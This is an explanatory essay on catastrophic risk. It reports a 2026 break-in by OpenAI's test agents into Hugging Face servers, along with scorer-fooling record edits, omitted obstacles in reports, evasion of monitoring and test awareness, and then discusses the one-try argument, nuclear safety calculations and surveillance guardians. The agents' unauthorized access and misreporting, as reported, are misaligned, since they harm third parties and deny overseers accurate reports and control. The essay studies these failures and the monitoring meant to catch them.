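| Start of the break-in to Hugging Face cutting off the agents | 11 to 13 July | about 2 days |
| Start of the break-in to OpenAI learning that its agents were responsible | 11 to 20 July | 9 days |
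| Start of the break-in to OpenAI reporting that it had shut down the model family mainly responsible | 11 to 23 July | 12 days |

The shutdown was not quite complete, because on 29 July OpenAI found another version of the model still running.

The harm was real but limited. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and similar credentials. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a Vietnamese report that draws on NBC, adds that they accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. It fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The clean-up took two weeks, according to a later lawsuit described in Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026).

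### Was it too fast to stop?

The attack moved faster than a team of human hackers could have, but Hugging Face stopped it in about two days. Its staff also used AI, which let them analyse the attackers' logs in hours instead of days, although the first commercial models they tried refused because the logs looked like an attack.

OpenAI had much longer to act. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. The company's managers had not understood what the messages meant.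 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

So the case is poor evidence that AI failures happen too fast to stop. Staff had weeks to act, but the people with the information did not see its importance. OpenAI also calculated that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A day's notice is more than enough under that rule, if the warning comes and people follow the rule.

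The warning does not always come. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September, so the government had no chance to respond for at least two months. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated two new cases "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

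Those agents were not causing a disaster, so nobody had to stop them to prevent one. If the harm had been irreversible, discovering it two months later would have been too late to prevent it. In the previous section's calculations, detection meant finding a hidden training run, but in these cases the company that owned the computers also failed to notice what was happening on them.

### The pauses and what followed

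On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the break-ins and locked away its parameters. It could do this because it had never published the model, but it expects open models to reach similar abilities soon.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This kind of training rewards a model for success. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

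On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that they coordinate on the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. AI company employees also called for pacing in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

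Later that month a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), the pause lasted 11 days.

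In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic was due to go public.

OpenAI kept both training pauses in place until it decided that its safeguards were ready. Together they lasted less than a month. OpenAI set the conditions for ending them and judged whether it had met them, and neither pause covered any other company. Such a pause can give engineers time to make repairs, but it does much less to slow the industry, because a rival that keeps working gains on the company that stops. OpenAI was also under obvious commercial pressure to resume.

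GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its own "High" threshold for the ability to help improve AI. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model behaved about as well as its predecessor in most tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It was also better at evading one kind of monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks that similar scores from a more capable model mean safety is losing ground. The same rate of bad behaviour does more damage when a model can do more, though his conclusion may be too harsh because the rate has not risen.

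California's attorney general sued OpenAI the day before the release. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and misled the public about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and Anthropic and Meta have said their own systems broke into places they should not have. The court has not yet ruled.

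### Small, visible failures

On one reading, AI failures are like Feynman's engine failures, which became rarer because engineers studied each one. Before the July break-in, METR had already counted 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, faked results or broke out of tests, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. People could respond to each incident. After July, OpenAI tightened its monitoring, gave staff clearer authority to stop a run, and began training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Without the break-in, it might have made these changes later or not at all.

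Companies that release AI gradually rely on this kind of learning. They use each new model in a limited way, see what goes wrong, and correct it before they build a stronger one. For example, when OpenAI used a more persistent model internally, the model often kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. OpenAI used what it learned to plan later releases.

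This reading depends on people seeing the failures. According to the California lawsuit, as reported by SGGP, OpenAI made public only 27 of its 80 or more incidents. If that figure is right, outsiders could learn from about a third of them at most. OpenAI has since searched its past records and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. This helped, but OpenAI found many of the cases only through that search, which it began because Hugging Face had caught one.

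Some of the lessons also did not last. The September incident came less than a month after OpenAI published its new safeguards. In October, METR and Redwood reported new weaknesses inside the company, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of unmonitored actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.

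### The "one try" argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the institute that drafted the strict treaty on AI training, draw a much darker conclusion from the same kind of history. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) separates the time before any AI could defeat humanity from the time after. Before that point, people can study a failure, switch off the system and try again, but afterward a system whose goals conflict with human survival would not let anyone switch it off. Engineers can test their safety methods only on the weaker systems, yet the methods have to work the first time on the stronger one.

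Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but some faults appear only in flight, when nobody can reach the probe to repair it. Experienced space agencies have lost probes to small mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is harder still, because an AI, unlike a probe, might work against the people trying to fix it.

On this view, the break-ins of 2026 all happened before the point at which a failure could not be undone. OpenAI could shut its agents down, and the agents were not trying to prevent that. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7 per cent of the agents' records they examined, which is worrying, but in the cases they saw the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not the people at OpenAI. They could not rule out alterations they had missed. A more capable system that wanted to mislead its developers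 would have had strong reason to alter the records first, so recovering from the July agents is weak evidence that people could recover from such a system.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave what is still probably the best reply in his 2022 essay *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that people have to get it right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn something useful from earlier failures. If each system is only slightly stronger than the one before it, the last system people could correct will be much like the first one they could not. Weaker systems that people trust may also help them monitor stronger ones.

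Suppose, using invented numbers, that without any earlier lessons the first uncorrectable system would have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal fault. Of that, 20 points come from faults that also occur in weaker systems, and 10 from faults that appear only once a system is strong enough to resist correction. If people halve the shared faults in each of four earlier generations, those 20 points shrink to about 1. The total risk falls to about 11 per cent, and more practice on weak systems can hardly lower it further. Christiano's reply to the one-try argument is strong if most faults are shared and weak if most are new, but nobody knows the proportions.

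Two facts suggest that weaker and stronger AI systems share many faults. First, the July agents did several things people have long feared from much stronger systems, such as working together without permission and gathering access their own tasks did not need. Second, OpenAI could find the beginnings of this behaviour in its training records, where unauthorized communication became more common as one run went on. People can study such behaviour now, well before it would be fatal.

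However, people may learn less from tests as models improve. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. A model that behaves differently in tests could pass every check during the period when failures can be corrected, then fail later. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on this, but such behavior would make the two periods differ much more than they would from the change in ability alone.

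The one-try argument also assumes that some system will become strong enough to resist everyone at once, which the break-ins cannot test. The July agents reached production servers at one company, and that company was able to cut off their access. A system that no government or company could switch off would be a very large step beyond that. People would have many chances to learn if that step took many generations of models, but almost none if it took one or two.

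### Warning or lucky escape?

OpenAI calls the July break-in a "warning shot". Whether that name fits depends partly on what stopped the attack, as with the near failures of 1962. Hugging Face's monitoring was meant to stop such attacks and would probably work again on a similar one. But the attack was already fading. Many of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the investigators do not know why. If the cause was an unrelated time limit or a crash, people might credit the defenders with an outcome that was partly luck.

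Wijk and colleagues did not assess whether the agents could have done much worse, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. Some agents refused to join the attack, and a few tried to prevent others from copying private data. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Unlike independent people, copies of the same model tend to make the same choice, so a single bad tendency can affect the behaviour of hundreds of agents at once.

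Counting the incidents does not settle the question, just as it did not for nuclear near failures. The systems involved probably could not have caused a catastrophe, so even 80 losses of control without one are very little evidence about systems that could.

A falling rate of incidents for a given amount of use, measured the same way each time, would be better evidence. A rising total is hard to interpret because OpenAI is searching harder than it did in June and its agents are doing more work. It would also help if developers predicted what the next failure would look like and which safeguard should catch it. If that safeguard did catch it, that would be a sign that they understood the system. If something else caught it, or nothing did, they would know they had been lucky, even if the harm was small.

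Outsiders could check such predictions only if companies let them see the failures. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. In November OpenAI announced a trial in which METR, Apollo Research and two other groups will study its internal systems. The business site Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

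## The Trinity and Castle Bravo calculations and the use of unproven premises

Developers can study an AI break-in after it happens, but the argument about restraint depends mostly on disasters that have never happened. Nobody has made a nuclear bomb from glass and metal, and nobody has shown that an AI system could end civilization. Critics therefore say the argument is speculative. The physicists who built early nuclear weapons also faced unproven dangers. Before the Trinity test they worried about a catastrophe that could not happen, and before Castle Bravo they overlooked a real danger.

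### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how nuclear weapons might work. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). That year, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a bomb could make hydrogen nuclei in air and water fuse, releasing energy that could cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, who called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk it.

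The physicists calculated whether fusion could spread through air, which would require each newly heated region to gain energy faster than it lost it. Most of the gain would come from collisions between nitrogen nuclei, and most of the loss from the radiation of hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists assumed that every collision energetic enough to bring two of them into contact would cause a reaction. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

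Three of them described the work in a 1946 report, the year after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. They found it disquieting that the margin narrowed at extremely high temperatures, but no bomb they were considering could heat enough air to those temperatures. By the report's figures, doing so would have taken more than 1,000 tonnes of nuclear fuel used with perfect efficiency, while the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Bethe was more confident, recalling in a 1991 interview, quoted by undefined314 on the website Physics Forums, that Konopinski's work had put the question to rest.

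The physicists were right, since neither Trinity nor any of the hundreds of later nuclear explosions in the atmosphere ignited it. Teller's worry was unfounded, but it was still worth checking, because the check took a few people some time and a mistake could have killed everyone.

### The reaction that Castle Bravo's designers missed

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) that the maximum predicted yield was 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, 2.5 times that maximum.

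The fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the rest was lithium-7. The designers knew that neutrons would split lithium-6 and produce tritium, which fuses easily with heavy hydrogen. They expected lithium-7 to add almost nothing, but fast neutrons also split lithium-7, and the extra tritium produced much of the unexpected energy. At the Berkeley meeting 12 years earlier, Konopinski had urged his colleagues to investigate tritium, so the designers understood what it would do but didn't expect so much of it.

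Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The ignition calculation was meant to find the worst case, so the physicists used pessimistic figures wherever they were unsure. The Bravo designers wanted a good estimate of the yield and left out a reaction that they thought unimportant. Pessimistic figures protect against getting a number wrong, but not against leaving out a process. The ignition calculation could also have left one out, which is a good reason to accept the physicists' advice about further work.

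### When a safety argument might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to make a general point about reports that put the risk of a catastrophe very low. Such a report gives the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*)

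where P(*X*|*A*) means the probability of *X* given *A*. The report supplies only P(*X*|*A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 per cent if the argument is flawed. The second term, the risk from a flawed argument, is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The total risk is almost exactly that, about 10,000 times the report's figure. The table applies the same assumptions to other claims.

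| Risk claimed in the report | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 991 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Zero | 1 in 100,000 |

The correction is trivial for large risks, but for tiny ones it far exceeds the original estimate. When a report puts a risk below about one in a million, the figure hardly matters compared with the quality of the argument behind it.

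A one-in-1,000 chance that a calculation is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. Castle Bravo's designers had the right theory but an incomplete model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

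Their main example is particle accelerators, which some people feared might create strangelets, the clumps of strange matter in one of Bostrom's scenarios. A safety analysis for an American accelerator put this risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake in each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one. After the accelerator had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument, which had ignored the effect now called the anthropic shadow. When they corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The original argument was flawed but its conclusion was still true, which is probably what usually happens when physicists get a safety argument slightly wrong.

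Independent arguments reduce the problem. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva gave three reasons not to fear black holes. They would evaporate. If they didn't, they could not lose their electric charge. If they could both persist and lose their charge, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one-in-100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend that a second team try to prove the danger is real while the first tries to assess it neutrally.

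### The same formula can inflate any danger

The weak point in the calculation is P(*X*|not *A*), the risk if the argument is flawed. The worked example sets it at 1 per cent, but no measurement supports that figure. Changing it to one in a million lowers the total risk from one in 100,000 to about one in 500 million. Someone who wants to make a danger look large could therefore choose a larger number.

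Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it, and the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils. But it applies only when there is no reason to think one choice is more dangerous than the other, and an inventive person can come up with a reason for almost anything.

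Unlimited stakes make this much worse. Suppose someone claims that a new machine has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of ending humanity, and that humanity would otherwise have 10^20 descendants. The expected loss is 100,000 lives, so banning the machine would seem to justify an enormous sacrifice. If the number of possible descendants has no limit, any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice. Philosophers compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists.

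The precautions also have unproven dangers. Worldwide surveillance might lead to a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, and any argument that it would be safe has some chance of being flawed. A useful comparison has to use finite stakes, instead of the infinite ruin that Taleb and colleagues assume, and apply the formula to the precautions as well as to the danger.

The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose somebody argues that advanced AI is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, but the argument has an even chance of being flawed. If the risk is 5 per cent when the argument is flawed, the total risk is 52 per cent. That is still terrible, but it leaves much more room for trying to build AI safely.

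### Why sceptics distrust estimates of AI risk

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the pencil objection's worry about tiny probabilities does not apply to AI, because most published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too high for the objection to matter much. This reply works only if those estimates deserve some trust, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think they deserve none.

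*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) describes three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers use records of similar events, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid from the physics of impacts and the frequency of small ones, but there is no comparable theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting tournament from late 2022 in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The table shows both groups' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

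| Group | Lower quarter of estimates | Median | Upper quarter of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% or less | 3% | 12% or more |
| Skilled forecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% or more |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and few people changed their minds. These figures are four years old, so the participants had not seen the AI models or break-ins of 2026. Other estimates are further apart. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10 per cent. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which would put an optimist's upper limit near 0.015 per cent.

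Forecasters' track records do not help much either. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from their record. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or join forecasting groups, which would push the estimates up.

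Their objection is partly political. They think a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a number without a method behind it does not justify doing so. C. P. Snow called his forecast a certainty and it failed, which gives this view some support.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines a risk as speculative if we do not know whether it is zero and further research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put the risk of an AI turning catastrophically against human interests in this category. They expect that organizations will give AI important decisions only after it has done well at less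 important ones, so a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail long before it could do much damage. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can look for it by examining a system's internal workings and by using other AI.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) disputes a different argument for high estimates of risk. Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems with a wide variety of goals would seek power, roughly because having more options helps with almost any goal. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who doubts that existential risks are as high as many people claim, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges and do not establish the conclusion that the argument for catastrophe needs. If he is right, this removes one reason for alarm but does not prove that AI will not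 seek power. We would still have to estimate the risk without the theorems, just as we would after rejecting a safety argument.

### Replies to the sceptics

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between speculative and ordinary risks. They treat nuclear war as an ordinary risk, but forecasters disagree widely about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode trust between people, without having a precise model of that. The paper accepts that AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than nuclear war, but treats this as a difference of degree.

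The AI Futures Project's main example of the harm from waiting is Covid-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a dispute between people who expected the virus to keep spreading exponentially and people who relied on the fact that very bad scenarios are usually wrong. The second group was badly wrong. The AI Futures Project admits that other scares proved unfounded, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, so one famous case does not show which habit works better on average. Its narrower complaint is that sceptics move from "nobody knows the risk" to acting as if the risk were zero.

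That seems fair against some sceptics and partly fair against Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not claim to know that the risk is zero. However, they wrote in a 2024 essay that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented under it that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Sceptics also make predictions that people can test. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, claims that some of the 2025 essay's predictions, about how well AI would forecast events and persuade people, have already failed or soon will.

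The break-ins of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI's agents behaved badly in tests, before anyone had trusted them with critical decisions, and the company withdrew the model responsible, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But the staff missed warnings for weeks and the agents attacked another company during the tests, so a failure in testing was more harmful than the essay assumed.

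Nobody has a calculation for AI like the ignition calculation. There is no agreed argument that a very capable system would be safe, so there is no tiny claimed risk for the flawed-argument formula to correct. There is also no agreed argument that such a system would be dangerous. The people who give figures of 0.4 per cent and 12 per cent are both describing how convincing they find a set of informal arguments.

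### When an unproven premise is worth acting on

Teller's worry deserved attention and the worry about the pencil does not, although neither danger was real. The difference depends partly on whether there is a known mechanism, whether anyone can test it, whether there are early signs, and whether the response takes few resources and can be reversed.

| Premise | Known mechanism? | Possible test? | Early signs? | Cheap and reversible response? |
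|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb ignites the air | Yes, nuclear fusion | Yes, by calculation | No | Yes, more physics |
| Dropping a pencil ends the world | No | No | No | None needed |
| Someone finds an easy nuclear bomb | No | Only by looking for it | No | No, if governments must ban glass |
| AI helps a small group cause a pandemic | Yes | Yes, in laboratory trials with harmless viruses | Mixed | Yes, such as screening DNA orders |
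| An AI system defeats all human control | In part | Only on weaker systems | Some, in 2026 | Monitoring is, a long worldwide halt is not |

The mechanism matters most because it prevents people from inventing dangers without limit. It does not have to be complete. Physicists in 1942 did not know how often nitrogen nuclei react, but they knew what would have to happen for the air to burn, so they knew what to calculate. Someone who says AI will kill everyone should likewise be able to say which abilities it would need and what people would see if it were acquiring them.

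A test is most valuable when its result will arrive in time to act on. Astronomers had seven years to track the asteroid YR4 before its possible impact, so it was sensible to wait for more measurements. With AI, nobody knows when a catastrophe might happen, and tests on weaker systems may not settle how a stronger one would behave. These are reasons to take some action before the evidence is complete, but they do not determine how much.

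The cost of the response determines how much the other three matter. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. In a population of 8 billion, it would save an expected 24 million lives if the risk is 3 per cent, 3 million if it is 0.38 per cent, and 120,000 if it is 0.015 per cent. A measure that costs a few billion dollars and does little other harm would be worth adopting in all three cases. If it costs several per cent of world output every year, whether it is worth adopting depends on which estimate is right, so the sceptics' doubts about the estimates matter a great deal.

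Reversibility is harder to judge than cost. A company that delays publishing a model can publish it later, but it cannot recall one it has published. Government restrictions, however, can last much longer than intended. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and officials eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits on AI would have to grow stricter each time training became cheaper, and that a government relying on them would be poorly protected when they failed. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work wherever an attack comes from, such as helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software.

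Resilience is a good answer to attacks that people can survive and learn from, but it is less convincing for a failure that is over before anyone can adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan's case for it depends on their view that such failures are unlikely. Both sides support several of the same measures, including more openness from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, reports of serious incidents and international cooperation. The AI Futures Project describes its opponents as about 75 per cent allies. The two sides mainly disagree about more expensive measures, such as licences for AI developers or a ban on the largest training runs. The case for those measures would be much stronger if researchers found that no known method could correct dangerous behaviour in the systems they can still switch off.

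## Worldwide surveillance as a remedy, and its own single failure

Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world might need much stronger measures than licences for AI developers and bans on large training runs. If almost anyone could devastate civilization, the police would have to stop nearly every attempt in every country before it succeeded. He describes surveillance and global governance strong enough to do this. Together they would amount to a guardian, meaning a single human or AI authority with the power to prevent catastrophic acts everywhere.

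### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls his imagined surveillance system the "High-tech Panopticon", after an old prison design in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive, including the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a human officer at a monitoring station watches and listens, and can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and cars.

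The system's software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both people and software watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use such a system.

He calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the system cost about $140 a person each year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is his imagined future price, not an estimate of the current cost. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

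Making the surveillance system reliable would be harder than making it cheap. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, would each make one attempt, and that any success would be fatal. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000. It could miss far more if devastation took hundreds of successful attacks, as with the glass-and-metal bomb.

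False alarms would also be a problem. Bostrom expects that after losing a few great cities, the public would accept jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, staying within that ratio would require a system that wrongly accused no more than one person in 10,000. The officers would also have to judge the alerts correctly, which OpenAI's staff failed to do before the break-in at Hugging Face.

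### Global governance, and why it might have to come first

National surveillance would leave gaps wherever a government refused to take part. Bostrom thinks that if a single release of a microbe could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to leave its citizens unmonitored, even if its constitution protected their privacy. Surveillance also does little to restrain governments. He points out that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

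He therefore considers a global authority that could settle the most serious disputes between states. If a nuclear first strike became safe for the attacker, the authority could order every state to dismantle its weapons and send inspectors to check. It might also keep some weapons itself, in case a state tried to rebuild. He thinks research could safely continue with both this authority and the surveillance system in place.

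A surveillance system and treaties might both have to exist before the danger appears, because the system would take many years to build and treaties can take decades. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it for mass destruction. Governments might have only days or hours to respond. Bostrom suggests that they could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on, but argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic.

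Bostrom gives "no judgment" on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He claims only that a vulnerable world would be one reason to want stronger policing and global governance, and that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. That reason supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization. A system that records everything would be hard to limit to those purposes.

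### An AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny" in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011). This machine guardian would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work, helping to end disease and scarcity, and avoiding anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. People would use that time to work out how to build the more intelligent AI safely.

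Goertzel bases his case on the beliefs that nobody can halt technological progress, that mass destruction is getting cheaper, and that people are becoming less able to monitor what others develop. He also thinks an AI nanny would be much easier to build than a far more intelligent AI that could be trusted to do good. He calls such a nanny odious, but he says the same of government, which he regards as necessary.

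Goertzel answers the worry that a nanny would become a dictator by arguing that the corrupting effect of power is a fact about human psychology. That is fair, but a nanny could do great harm without any lust for power. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was scoring them. Goertzel accepts that people might specify the nanny's goals badly, so he would instruct it to listen to anyone who thought it had misunderstood those goals, though he admits that it could misunderstand that instruction too. He also considers what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw soon after the nanny took control, when it was too late to undo the mistake, but he offers no answer beyond "Oops."

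Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, that designing a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of designing a safe superintelligence. If so, the nanny would not give people more time to find the solutions, because they would need them before they switched it on. Goertzel replies that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly rewrites itself, and that a nanny would not rewrite itself much. That removes one problem, but people would still have to specify the nanny's goals correctly the first time.

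*First human upload as AI Nanny* says that Goertzel's AI nanny would still be superintelligent and hard to control. It proposes instead a copy of a human mind running on a computer, which would differ less from us. People might understand such a guardian better, but one person's mind would hold power over everyone and would never have to die.

### The guardian's own failure

A guardian is a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown brings down the whole system. Bostrom applies the phrase to world government. If a destructive ideology or a special interest captured such a government, its rulers might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. That one failure could be impossible to undo, and nobody outside the government could stop it.

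Engineers, officers and administrators could misuse the system, as could the ruler at the top. Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. If there were five, each with a 10 per cent chance of being captured, the chance of all five being captured would be one in 100,000 if the captures were independent. But an ideology popular enough to capture one party would probably reach the others, so the true figure could be much closer to 10 per cent. The safeguard could also weaken the system's protection. If all five had to approve each urgent action, and each correctly agreed 95 per cent of the time, they would block about 23 per cent of the needed actions.

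Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that a guardian would have strong reasons to misbehave even if it stayed loyal to its mission. To prevent catastrophes for centuries, it would have to stay in power, so it would suppress dissent. It would also want to stop harmless inventions that made rival groups rich, the way merchants and industrialists once grew rich and challenged Europe's landowners. It would want nuclear weapons and a powerful AI for itself, two of the technologies people fear most.

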